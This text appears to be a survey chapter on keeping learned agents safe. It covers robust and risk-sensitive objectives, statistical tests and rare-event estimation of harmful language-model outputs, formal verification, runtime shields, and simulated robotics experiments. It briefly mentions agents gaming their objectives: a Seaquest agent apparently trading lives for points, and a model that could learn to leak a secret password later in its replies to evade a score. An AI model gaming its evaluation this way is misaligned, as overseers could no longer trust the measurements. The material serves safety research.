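If the probability of leaving were known, the discounted times in A and B would always add up to 2, so the agent would trade one for the other at a fixed rate. When the probability is uncertain, the robust problem uses a 75% chance that leaving succeeds to evaluate the reward and a 25% chance to evaluate the constraint. No single world has both probabilities, and the trade-off is no longer linear.

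The paper's formulas imply that the best policy that meets the constraint tries to leave on 42% of its steps in A, with a worst-case reward of 1.727. No value of λ makes training choose this policy. The best response is never to leave when λ is below about 2.45, and always to leave when it is above. At 2.45 those two policies tie at 1.755, and the 42% policy scores less than either. In the two-route example, by contrast, the coin-toss policy was one of the best responses when λ was exactly 40, so a small correction could keep training at that policy.

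This failure of strong duality depends on which policies are allowed, and Ma and colleagues mention other work that proves strong duality for a different class of policies. A developer who picks "always leave" for 45% of runs and "never leave" for the rest meets the constraint on average and gets the full 1.755. But in the other 55% of runs, the agent does nothing towards the constraint. When the constraint concerns safety, this is a poor approach, much like deploying a policy drawn at random from the training history.

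Ma and colleagues say only that multiplier methods may fail, because a particular algorithm might still converge despite a duality gap. Their own method uses no multiplier. If the current policy violates a constraint in the worst case, the method updates the policy to reduce that violation. Otherwise it updates the policy to increase the reward, and it keeps the best acceptable policy found so far. After T rounds, their bound on the shortfall in reward has one part that shrinks as 1/√T and another proportional to the width of the uncertainty set. More training does not remove the second part, which is larger when the developer knows less about the world.

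### Measures of tail risk

A risk measure turns the whole distribution of returns into one number. CVaR at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of cases. For the fast route with α = 5%, those cases are the 2% in which the agent destroys something and another 3% that go well:

(0.02 × (−100) + 0.03 × 10) / 0.05 = −34.

Some authors define CVaR as the average of all returns at or below the α-quantile, the return at the edge of the worst fraction. That works when returns vary smoothly. Here the 5% quantile is 10, every run is at or below it, and the formula gives the ordinary mean of 7.8. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, use a definition that avoids the problem. They write it for costs, and for a return X it becomes

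CVaR_α(X) = max over w, of w − E[max(w − X, 0)]/α.

In the example, the best w is 10, which gives a CVaR of 10 − 0.02 × 110/0.05 = −34. CVaR equals the mean when the tail includes every case (α = 100%), and it approaches the worst possible return as α approaches zero. The fast route has the better CVaR only if the tail includes more than 73% of cases, so nearly any concern for the tail favours checking.

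Entropic risk has no sharp edge between the tail and the rest. It is

ERM_λ(X) = −(1/λ) · log E[exp(−λX)],

where λ > 0 now sets the degree of caution. Each outcome enters through an exponential, so a return of −100 can outweigh many returns of 10. With λ = 0.001 the fast route scores 7.68, close to its mean. With λ = 0.01 it scores 6.07, and with λ = 0.1 it scores −60.9. The choice reverses at about λ = 0.0055.

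That sensitivity makes λ hard to set, and the meaning of λ also depends on the units of reward. If a developer counts rewards in cents instead of dollars, the same λ represents a hundred times as much caution. CVaR does not have this problem, because multiplying every reward by 100 just multiplies the CVaR by 100.

Spectral risk measures generalise CVaR. Each is a weighted average of outcomes ranked from worst to best, with weights that add up to one and never increase as outcomes improve. CVaR is the case that gives equal weight to everything in the tail and none to the rest. A developer who wants to protect against disasters without ignoring normal performance could take half the mean plus half the 5% CVaR. An outcome in the worst 5% then counts 21 times as much as one outside it. The fast route, with a mean of 7.8 and a 5% CVaR of −34, scores (7.8 − 34)/2 = −13.1.

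| Objective | Setting | Fast route | Checked route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% failure rate | 7.8 | 7 |
| Worst-case mean | Failure rate up to 5% | 4.5 | 7 |
| CVaR | Worst 5% of cases | −34 | 7 |
| Entropic risk | λ = 0.01 | 6.07 | 7 |
| Spectral risk | Half mean, half 5% CVaR | −13.1 | 7 |

The checked route scores better under every objective except the mean. The size of its advantage is not very informative, because it results mostly from a setting the developer chose.

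### Training on the tail

To train a network for CVaR, a developer needs to know how a small change in the policy would change the tail. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, give a standard estimate from a batch of B runs. Leaving out a correction for uneven sampling, it is

gradient ≈ (1/αB) · sum, over runs with R ≤ q, of (R − q) · ∇log π(run).

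R is a run's return, and q is the cutoff return for the worst fraction α of runs in the batch. The last factor is the change to the network that would make the run's actions more likely. Since R − q is never positive, the update only makes bad runs less likely and never directly reinforces good ones.

Suppose the policy takes each route half the time and a batch of 1,000 runs includes ten catastrophes. The worst 5% is 50 runs: the ten catastrophes and 40 checked runs with a return of 7, so q is 7. The 40 checked runs contribute nothing to the update, because R − q is zero. Each catastrophe has a weight of −107, and all ten happened on the fast route, so the policy moves towards checking. The other 990 runs have no effect on the update, though they took just as much compute to produce.

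In a smaller batch of 50 runs, about 25 take the fast route, and the chance that none of them ends in catastrophe is 60%. If none does, the worst runs are checked ones. If these all return exactly 7, the update is zero. If some checks take longer than others and the returns vary a little around 7, the update makes the slowest checked runs less likely, which pushes the policy towards the fast route. So CVaR does not reduce a danger that is missing from the batch, and may increase it.

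Early in training, the discarded runs may be the ones that matter most. If an agent fails 95% of its tasks, always with the same score, then the worst 5% of runs are all failures, q equals that score, and the update is exactly zero. The agent could have learned what to do from the 50 successes in a batch of 1,000, but they lie outside the tail and are discarded.

Chaudhary and colleagues adopt a remedy from earlier work on risk-averse reinforcement learning. Training begins with the whole batch, so the policy first learns from successes, and later narrows to the worst runs. They also start from a model that has already learned from good examples, and they stress that each batch needs enough difficult cases. Someone therefore has to know which cases are difficult. The prompt is a clue when a language model completes unpleasant text, but when an agent clears a server, the difficult cases look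 like all the others.

### Tail risk as model error

The worst-case mean of 4.5 and the CVaR of −34 measure different things, but either number can also be calculated using the other approach. Chow and colleagues considered an opponent that can multiply the probability of each step by a factor of its choice, as long as the probabilities still add up to one and the product of the factors along any run is at most 1/α. They proved that the worst mean return this opponent can cause equals the CVaR at level α.

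For α = 5%, the limit is 20. The opponent multiplies the 2% failure rate by 20 to get 40%, and the mean becomes 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 100 = −34, the same as before. The calculation also works from a failure rate back to α. A failure rate of 5% is 2.5 times the estimate, so α = 1/2.5 = 40%, and the CVaR over the worst 40% of cases is (0.02 × (−100) + 0.38 × 10)/0.4 = 4.5. A developer who finds it hard to choose α can therefore ask how many times too low the estimated failure rate might be, and take the reciprocal.

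Ni and Lai (2024) combine the two concerns in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk*. If the true probabilities may be up to K times the estimates, the worst CVaR at level α over all of these models equals the ordinary CVaR at level α/K. For the fast route with K = 2.5 and α = 5%, the level is 2% and the result is −100. Direct calculation gives the same result, because at a true failure rate of 5%, the worst 5% of cases are all catastrophes.

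Entropic risk has a similar interpretation, but the opponent's changes carry a penalty instead of having a fixed limit. The penalty is 1/λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For λ = 0.01, the opponent's best choice is to raise the failure rate to about 5.8%. This lowers the mean to 3.65, and adding the penalty of 2.42 gives the 6.07 in the table.

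The limit on the product matters a great deal over longer tasks because, as Chow and colleagues point out, it stops the worst from happening at every step. Suppose the agent does ten independent clearing jobs in a row, always by the fast route, with a mean total of 78. The CVaR of the total over the worst 5% of cases is about −48, since those cases contain about 1.3 catastrophes on average. If CVaR is instead applied at each job in turn and the result carried forward, every job has an effective failure rate of 40%, and the total is −340. Checking all ten jobs earns 70.

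The step-by-step version is a robust decision process with a rectangular set, so it is easy to compute but far too cautious. The whole-run version, which is usually the one people want, corresponds to a non-rectangular set. Grand-Clément notes that the opponent's factors must in general depend on everything that has happened so far, because that determines how much of the limit is left. This makes the whole-run version harder to optimise.

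Entropic risk largely avoids the dilemma. Without discounting, applying it job by job gives the same result as applying it to the total. For ten fast jobs at λ = 0.01, both give about 60.7. Grand-Clément reports that, under fairly general assumptions, it is the only family of risk measures with this property. At its two extremes, it becomes the mean and the worst possible outcome.

### Returns, models and distance

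None of these objectives contains the margin function. Robust decision processes protect the mean return from errors in the model, and risk measures deal with low returns. A car that passes a pedestrian at ten centimetres and arrives early has a high return, so the near miss never appears in the tail. A shopping assistant that buys the wrong lamp for $30 may have a very low return even though it has $20 of margin left.

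Low returns can also come mostly from harmless failures. Suppose an agent times out in 6% of runs, for a return of −20, destroys an archive in 0.1%, for a return of −100, and gets 10 in the rest. Its CVaR over the worst 5% of runs is −21.6. Preventing every archive from being destroyed would raise that by 1.6, while reducing timeouts from 6% to 4% would raise it by 5.4, so training would have more to gain from reducing timeouts. Lowering α to 0.1% would limit the tail to runs that destroy an archive, but then only one run in a thousand would fall in it.

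The developer can make the objectives agree by defining the return of a run as its smallest margin. If the uncertainty set then contains every disturbance within the known bound, the worst-case value equals the safety value and carries the same guarantee. CVaR approaches this guarantee only as α approaches zero. For example, if a car's smallest margin is 8 metres in 99% of runs and −1 metre (a crash) in the other 1%, its CVaR over the worst 5% of runs is (0.01 × (−1) + 0.04 × 8)/0.05 = 6.2 metres. The CVaR is well above zero despite the crashes because most of the runs in the tail have an 8-metre margin, which raises the average.

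Agreement therefore requires a margin function, which language agents usually lack. A return, like the label from Christiano's oracle, requires only a judge of finished runs, so tail objectives are more practical than barriers for language agents. However, the quality of the scores and the range of cases scored limit how much protection tail objectives provide.

Neither approach covers a hazard that is missing from both the samples and the uncertainty set. Ni and Lai note that an outcome with zero probability in the model keeps zero probability under every error their method allows, because those errors multiply the model's probabilities. If the uncertainty set instead contains all distributions within a fixed distance of the estimated probabilities, measured by the sum of the absolute differences, the opponent can give some probability to an outcome that has never occurred. But the outcome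 must still be on the list of states, with a reward attached.

The checked route has a value of 7 under every objective in the table and at every level of caution, because nobody has listed a way for it to fail. If the tool that looks for users of a file sometimes locks the archive, and the data is lost for good in 1% of runs, the true mean is 5.93 and the true CVaR over the worst 5% is −14.4. Lowering α or widening the range of failure rates for the fast route will only make the agent more certain to choose the checked one.

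## What a check after training can establish

Test runs can reveal a hazard that nobody listed. If the developer runs the finished agent on copies of real servers, with the real tool for finding a file's users, the tool will lock some archives and their data will be lost. Somebody has to recognise the loss, as Christiano's oracle did, but it doesn't have to be predicted. If 1% of runs lose data, the developer needs 69 runs for an even chance of seeing a loss.

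### Counting failures

If runs are independent and each fails with probability p, the probability that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The fast route fails 2% of the time, so it has a 55% chance of completing 30 runs without a failure. Thirty clean runs are therefore weak evidence that a policy fails less often than that.

To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 2%, the developer needs a test that a policy with a 2% failure rate would pass at most 5% of the time. That takes 149 runs with no failures, or 236 runs with one failure. At the same confidence, showing that the rate is below a small limit p takes about 3/p runs with no failures, so a limit of one in a million takes about three million runs. At ten minutes each, those runs would take 57 years on one machine, or three weeks on 1,000 machines. Even that limit may be too loose for a popular service. *Estimating Tail Risks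 in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that answers a million queries a day and fails once in a million will produce about one harmful output every day.

These figures apply only to cases like the ones in the test. If the test servers are tidier than real ones, 149 clean runs are weak evidence of the failure rate on real servers.

A language model can also give different answers to the same request, so trying each request once can miss failures. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

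### Estimating rare failures

Importance sampling makes failures common in the test and then corrects for the change. The developer runs an altered system that fails more often, and gives each failed run a weight. *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) sets out the standard formula:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) · sum, over failed runs, of P(run)/Q(run).

N is the number of runs, P is the probability of a run under the original system, and Q is its probability under the altered one. Suppose the original fails once in 10,000 runs, the altered system fails half the time, and the alteration makes every failure 5,000 times as likely. In 500 runs of the altered system, about 250 fail, each with a weight of P/Q = 1/5,000, so the estimate of the original's failure rate is 0.05/500 = 0.0001. If we ran the original 500 times instead, there would be a 95% chance of seeing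 no failures.

This estimate is correct on average, but a single test can be misleading if the alteration doesn't make every kind of failure more common. Suppose half of the original system's failures are of a kthat the altered system produces no more often than the original does. A test of 500 runs will contain none of them about 98% of the time. The estimate will then be about half the true rate, and nothing in the data will show the error.

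Angell and colleagues build the altered model by adding a vector to the original's internal activations. The vector is the difference between the model's average activations on unsafe and safe examples. To keep the two models similar, the researchers can mix the models' predictions or switch back to the original partway through an answer. Their method needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many answers as ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

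They also found that small changes in wording could greatly change how often a model gave a harmful answer. They estimated that Phi-4 would answer a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes harmfully about once in a million tries. For the one of 25 ordinary rewordings most likely to produce a harmful answer, the figure was 19%. A precise estimate for one request may therefore be of little use in predicting how the model will respond when another user words it differently.

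The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single answers. When a run has several turns, the weight it gets in the estimate is the product of one ratio per turn. If the altered agent is 1.2 times as likely as the original to take each of 50 actions, the weight is about 1/9,100. Small differences in the probability of each action therefore compound into huge differences in weight, and a few runs can dominate the estimate.

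*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) avoids these weights on altered runs by always sampling from the original model. It devotes more of its samples to partial outputs that seem likely to end in the rare event. This requires a way to score unfinished runs. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which is motivated by agents, explains that such a score is hard to learn because ordinary sampling produces only one failure to learn from per 1/p runs.

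The lowest probabilities are for narrowly defined events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000 that a model's top choice for the next token (a word or piece of a word) is one particular token. That event is an exact condition on the network's final activations, whereas an event such as the loss of a file that a colleague needed has no such definition.

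Adversarial search looks for a failure without estimating how often it happens. Developers may optimise prompts until one causes a failure, or retrain the model to bring out the behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that the search may find a failure too rare ever to occur in practice, or miss a common one because it explores the wrong kind of input or gets stuck. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) add in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous, even in a test.

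### Extrapolating from the highest scores

Jones and colleagues' own method can forecast failures from a test that contains none. It works as follows:

1. Draw test queries from the same distribution as future use, and estimate each query's probability p of producing the bad behaviour.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one estimate the fraction of queries that score at least that high.
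4. Fit a straight line relating the scores to the logarithms of these fractions.
5. Extend the line to the fraction 1/n, which gives a forecast of the highest score among n future queries, and convert that score back to a probability.

Suppose that, on a line fitted to a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has a p of at least 0.01% and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 0.1%. Between these points, −log p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. Because the line is straight, −log p falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast p for the worst query is therefore 0.56% among 10,000 queries, 2.1% among 100,000 and 5.4% among a million.

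Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several Claude models from 2024. Across all their settings, the forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the tests.

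Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a language model can calculate without generating answers. In a smaller experiment that examined whole answers, the researchers had to generate at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries. They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking and similar options under different system prompts, but only on multiple-choice questions.

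Schwarzer and Niekum identify two assumptions behind the forecast. The first is a log-linear tail, which means the points in step 4 keep following a straight line up to the size of the deployment. If the tail bends, the forecast can be too high or too low. The second is a representative test set, which must include the kinds of query that will score highest in deployment. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompts, in which case the line describes only the other prompts. A deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred of them.

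Schwarzer and Niekum found that the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested on real user prompts marked as toxic. They scored each prompt by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. They also prove that two sets of queries can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have very different worst cases in a large enough deployment.

An agent's score could come from a margin function, if somebody can define one. If the developer has only a judge who says whether a run failed, they have to repeat each task many times to estimate the agent's probability of failing it.

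### Proving a property of the network

Formal verification covers every input in a given set, including those nobody would think to test. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes a property as a precondition and a postcondition. For a robot with an obstacle straight ahead, the precondition could be the set of all sensor readings within a known error of the true ones. The postcondition would be that the policy does not output a command to go forward.

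One way to check a property is bound propagation, which calculates a range of possible values for every unit in the network, layer by layer. Suppose a tiny network takes a car's offset x from the centre of its lane, between −1 and 1 metre, and outputs a steering effort. It has two hidden units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and the output is their sum. The property to check is that the effort never exceeds 1.5.

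Each unit lies between 0 and 1, so the calculation bounds their sum between 0 and 2, which is too loose to prove the property. The true maximum is 1 because the units are never both positive, but the calculation treats them as independent. If the verifier splits the inputs at x = 0, one unit is always zero in each half, so the upper bound on the sum falls to 1 in both halves. This proves the property.

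Current tools use tighter bounds than simple ranges, and split either the inputs or the behaviour of individual units. In the worst case, the number of splits grows exponentially. A network with 40 units that can each be on or off has up to 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, combinations. Marzari and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-hard.

Verification can end in a proof, a counterexample or no decision. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe the tool NNV, which first runs the network on a fixed number of inputs to look for a violation. If it finds none, it calculates rough bounds on the output and then tighter ones, until it has a proof or runs out of time. An undecided result is not evidence that the network is unsafe. Even if a rough bound includes a forbidden output, that is not a counterexample,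 because the network might never produce it.

Verification tools have become quite good at the problems researchers set for them. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the 3,373 problems in the main track, finding 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent, came second.

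The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, but a network's design can also make it hard to verify. One benchmark included two transformers, which share their basic design with language models. Its designers kept them to about 70,000 parameters each because transformers are hard to verify. The property to be verified concerned changes of at most 1/255 of the brightness range in a small image. Marzari and colleagues explain that transformers contain operations that break the assumptions of many verifiers, and that their inputs can be histories of any length.

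The verifiers themselves make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, solved 2,637 problems but also gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues suggest that the competition could eventually require tools to produce proofs that others can check.

### Proving safety over time

Most tools verify one decision at a time. They can prove that a car never accelerates when an obstacle is directly ahead, but the car may still be going too fast to stop. To prove that it never crashes, a verifier must combine the policy with a model of how the car moves. The verifier starts from a set of initial states and calculates a set that contains every state the car could be in after one step, then after two, and so on. If none of these sets overlaps the failure set, the policy is safe for the steps calculated.

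The calculated sets are usually larger than the true ones, and the errors accumulate. Suppose a drone circles 5 metres from a mast, moving an eighth of a turn per step, and starts somewhere in a square 1 metre wide. After eight steps, it is back in that square. But if the verifier encloses the possible positions in an upright square at each step, each square is √2 times as wide as the last. After eight steps, the square is 16 metres wide and contains the mast, so the result is undecided even though the drone never comes near the mast.

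In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024) tried to prove that a simulated spacecraft would reach another that it had to dock with. They divided the possible states into cells and worked out which cells the spacecraft could reach from which others. The proof required ruling out loops, but they kept finding possible ones, even with smaller cells. Other methods did produce proofs for this task, after changes to the training.

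Marzari and colleagues say that no standard benchmarks exist for verification over many steps, and that most methods assume at least an approximate model of the environment. For the spacecraft, that model is a few equations of motion. For an agent clearing old files, it would have to cover the server, its other users and everything they might need later.

Some methods are faster but give only probabilistic results. In one comparison in the survey, exactly calculating the region of inputs where an aircraft policy made unsafe choices took 6,352 seconds. A sampling method, RF-ProVe, found 90.5% of that region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. Knowing the region where a policy fails can help developers more than a single counterexample, because they can collect new training data from it.

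### Runtime filters

A runtime filter avoids the need to verify the policy. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains how to calculate one from a model of the environment. The calculation starts with the set of failure states and adds every state from which the environment could cause a failure at the next step, whatever the agent does. It then adds every state from which the environment could force the agent into the enlarged set, and repeats this until there are no more states to add. An action is safe if it cannot lead into the final set. For the braking car, the states outside the set are the ones with a safety value of at least zero.

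A filter can replace the policy's unsafe choices or offer it only safe actions. The size of the policy doesn't matter, because the filter checks actions without analysing the network. This is a large advantage over verification when the policy is a big neural network.

The guarantee is only as good as the model of the environment. Könighofer and colleagues write that current methods can handle models with billions of states, but that a filter can't protect against dangers the model leaves out. The filter also can't ensure that a camera system has correctly recognised an obstacle.

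The safe action that a filter falls back on depends on the task. A car can brake and a drone can land. Doing nothing is usually a good fallback for an agent about to delete a file. But stopping halfway through moving a database might leave the data in a worse state than finishing or never starting.

When no action is completely safe, a filter can allow actions that keep the risk below a limit. In Könighofer and colleagues' simulation of a delivery drone in wind, a filter that allowed no risk made the drone fly the long way round a building. Filters that allowed a 3% or 5% risk let it fly between buildings and earn a higher reward.

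A filter's limit on risk may not hold over the whole run. Könighofer and colleagues give an example in which an agent acts four times, each time choosing between a safe action and one with a 10% chance of failure. The filter is supposed to keep the total risk at or below 10%. It allows the risky action at each step, because the agent could act safely from then on. An agent that takes the risky action every time therefore fails with a probability of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. A filter that kept track of the risks already taken would prevent this, but it would be harder to compute and more restrictive.

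Developers of language agents rarely have a model they can use to calculate a filter, so they often train a guardrail to judge actions. The guardrail's judgments are predictions and need testing, just as the agent's do.

### Independence and repair

The best argument for a check after training is that it can use information that training did not. A policy that learns from a barrier function or a risk score may exploit errors in it, and checking the policy with the same measure will not reveal this. Schwarzer and Niekum, who train models so that their failures can be forecast more accurately, scored one model by the probability that its reply would begin with a secret password. In longer samples, the original model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 replies, and in 170 of those 388 only after the first token. Training against the score could therefore have taught the model to leak the password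 later. The test of longer replies showed that their trained models did not do this, which the score could not have shown.

A check can also provide the proof that a learned barrier function needs before anyone can rely on it. The proof is valid however the developer trained the network, so an outside organisation can verify the function if it has the network and a correct model of the environment.

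The main argument against relying on checks is that they find faults late and do not repair them. Mandal and colleagues first tried to verify an existing spacecraft controller with two hidden layers of 256 units. Verification was slow and produced counterexamples for many regions of the state space. In one, the spacecraft moved steadily away from its target before turning round. The verifier had found a real fault, but the team then had to train a smaller controller with a different reward and verify it from the beginning.

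Repeated attempts also weaken a statistical test. Suppose a developer trains 20 policies, each with a 2% failure rate, and releases one that completes 149 runs without a failure. Each policy has a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The developer can test the chosen policy again on 149 new runs, and it has only a 5% chance of passing again. But if the developer responds to each failure by training another policy and repeating both tests, one will eventually pass both by luck.

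## Experiments in simulated control and robotics

A crash in a simulator does no damage, so researchers can let a policy fail and count every failure, both during and after training. They can also train a second policy without the safety term and compare how often the two fail. Much of the experimental evidence for training policies to keep a safety margin comes from these comparisons, with pendulums, cars, drones and walking robots.

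### Intrinsic fear

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) is an early study of forgetting in deep Q-networks (DQNs), which are neural networks that estimate the future reward of each action. A DQN often learns from a store of recent experience. As the agent gets better at avoiding a catastrophe, examples of it become rare in the store. The network then forgets that catastrophic states are bad, and the agent returns to them. A larger penalty doesn't help, because the penalty is recorded in the examples and disappears from the store with them.

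Their game Adventure Seeker shows the problem. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves 0.01 left or right each turn, plus some random noise. The reward for a turn equals the position, but a player who goes past either end falls off. A good policy is to move right below some point and left above it. The DQN quickly learned to avoid falling, but with more training it collapsed into always moving right.

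Intrinsic fear adds a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability that a state will lead to catastrophe within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. When an episode ends in catastrophe, the states within the fear radius go into a danger buffer and the earlier ones into a safe buffer. With a radius of 5, an episode that ends in a fall after 100 steps adds 5 danger states and 95 safe ones. The fear model trains on equal numbers from each buffer, so half of its training examples are danger states however rare catastrophes become. The agent multiplies the fear model's output by a constant, the fear factor λ, and subtracts the result from the value it is learning to predict.

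In Adventure Seeker, λ was 40 and the agent could earn at most 1 per turn, so the penalty for even a 5% chance of falling was larger than any turn's reward. All the agents with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs.

The radius mattered in a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. With a short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. The failing agents' fear models predicted danger only in the last five moves, when it was already too late to save the pole. With a radius of 20, agents with intrinsic fear did far better than plain DQNs. Lipton and colleagues also tried showing a DQN its past catastrophes more often, without a fear model, and found no improvement. The benefit therefore seems to come from penalising the approach to a catastrophe.

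Results were less consistent on three Atari games, where every lost life counted as a catastrophe. In Freeway, the plain DQN earned no reward in the few thousand episodes allowed, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned quickly. In Asteroids, intrinsic fear brought more reward and fewer deaths. In Seaquest, it brought more reward but about as many deaths, and Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have been trading lives for points. Because the method only subtracts a fear penalty from the reward, enough points can outweigh the penalty, and its weight, λ, was just 0.5 in these games.

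None of the experiments showed a loss of reward. The paper proves a limit on the loss when the reward per step is between 0 and 1. If the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states, intrinsic fear lowers the average reward per step by at most λε. With λ = 40 and ε = 1%, the limit is 0.4, which is a weak guarantee when the maximum reward per step is 1. The limit is most useful when the best policy stays well away from danger states.

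### Cost budgets and Safety Gym

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave researchers a standard set of simulated tasks for comparing how well algorithms avoid harmful mistakes while they learn. A robot that runs into clutter, for example, incurs a cost. The accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei), proposed that the field adopt constrained reinforcement learning, which sets a budget for costs separately from the reward, as its main framework for safe exploration.

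They compared two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, with versions of both that used a multiplier, and with constrained policy optimisation (CPO). A multiplier rises only after the policy has exceeded its budget, whereas CPO chooses each update so that the new policy should stay close to the budget, and has a theoretical guarantee of this. Despite this guarantee, Safety Gym exposed CPO's limits, and the developers turned to other approaches. Multipliers remain in common use, including in both of the 2026 studies described below. According to Neurohive's *OpenAI Releases Safety Gym for Reinforcement Learning*, the algorithms of the time easily solved the simplest tasks but could not solve the hardest.

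Researchers have since moved to newer benchmarks. *GUARD* (2023) builds partly on Safety Gym. Safety-Gymnasium, also from 2023, offers a similar range of tasks, with a cost signal separate from the reward.

### Barriers during training

Intrinsic fear and cost budgets both learn from failures that have already happened, whereas a barrier function written in advance can prevent even the first failure. In *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) combined a barrier function with TRPO and another standard algorithm, DDPG. They used it to filter the learner's actions during training. The filter has to predict the next state, so it starts with a rough model, improves it from data and allows for the remaining uncertainty.

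One task was to keep a pendulum within 1 radian (57°) of upright. The rough model overstated the pendulum's mass and length by 40%. The pendulum never left the permitted range during training with the barrier, but both algorithms violated the limit severely without it. In the other task, the policy controlled the fourth of five cars in a line, and the barrier enforced a minimum gap of 2 metres. Policies with the barrier never broke that limit, whereas almost all trials without it had collisions, even late in training.

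The filter did not reduce reward, and TRPO learned faster and earned more with it. DDPG failed to find a good driving policy with or without the filter, but the filter still kept the car safe. This is an advantage over a penalty, which protects the car only if the policy has learned to respond to it.

A learner may also keep making unsafe proposals if a filter corrects every one and training ignores the corrections. Cheng and colleagues trained another network to imitate the filter's past corrections and added its output to the learner's proposals. In an early trial, the filter held the leaning pendulum at the edge of the permitted range. By the end of training, the pendulum moved quickly to upright and the filter no longer made any corrections.

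The paper assumes that a valid safe set is already available. Supplying one was easy for this pendulum, because at the edge of the range its motor could accelerate it more than three times as hard as gravity did. Rabiee and Safari (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, used a weaker motor and worked out a safe set from two hand-written backup controllers, one that could hold the pendulum upright and another that could hold it at 90°. A state counted as safe if either controller could bring the pendulum to that controller's resting position without breaking a limit on the way.

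The reward was highest at about 46°, outside the initial safe set. A filter based on the two controllers prevented every violation, but it also kept the learner away from its target. Rabiee and Safari therefore trained a third backup controller, which gradually enlarged the safe set until it included the target. With the larger set, the return rose and there were still no violations, whereas an unfiltered learner had several. However, the method calculates the set from the pendulum's equations of motion, and the filter must stay in place after training.

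### Removing the filter

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) wanted a policy that would not need its filter after training. They work with humanoid robots, which have little spare computing power and only noisy estimates of their own position. During training, the filter replaces unsafe actions, and the policy receives a penalty when its proposed action breaks the barrier condition. The penalty grows with the distance between the proposed action and the filter's replacement.

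In the main test, a simulated agent had to cross a flat area to a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The barrier function was the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall. The table gives the share of 1,000 random test environments in which each policy reached the goal.

| Safety method in training | Filter on during the test | Filter off during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
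| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not reported | 51.4% |

The policy trained with both kept most of its safety without the filter, though failures rose from 10 to 73 in 1,000. The policy trained with the filter alone did worse without it than the policy trained with no protection, presumably because the filter had hidden the results of the policy's mistakes.

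Most of the benefit seems to have come from the penalty. With 1,000 tests, the difference between 92.7% and 91.9% could easily be chance. The filter did make training safe, and policies trained with it learned faster. It may also have made the final policy more robust. When the researchers added noise to the agent's movements, the policy trained with both the penalty and the filter succeeded in 91.7% of environments with the filter off, compared with 87.6% for the policy trained with the penalty alone.

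The unprotected baseline was not strong. It lost 1 point for a collision, plus any progress it could still have made, but earned 20 for one step straight towards the goal at full speed. The barrier penalty had a weight of 100. A larger collision penalty might have closed part of the gap between 51.4% and 91.9%, but Yang and colleagues did not test one.

The researchers then trained policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation and ran them on the real robot without a filter. The robot walked around obstacles even when its speed command would have driven it into them. It also climbed steps 30 centimetres high, where it caught its feet and stumbled when running a policy trained without the barrier. These demonstrations show that the behaviour can carry over from simulation to a real robot. The paper does not count failures over repeated runs, so the demonstrations don't establish a failure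 rate.

### Avoiding a collision on a slippery road

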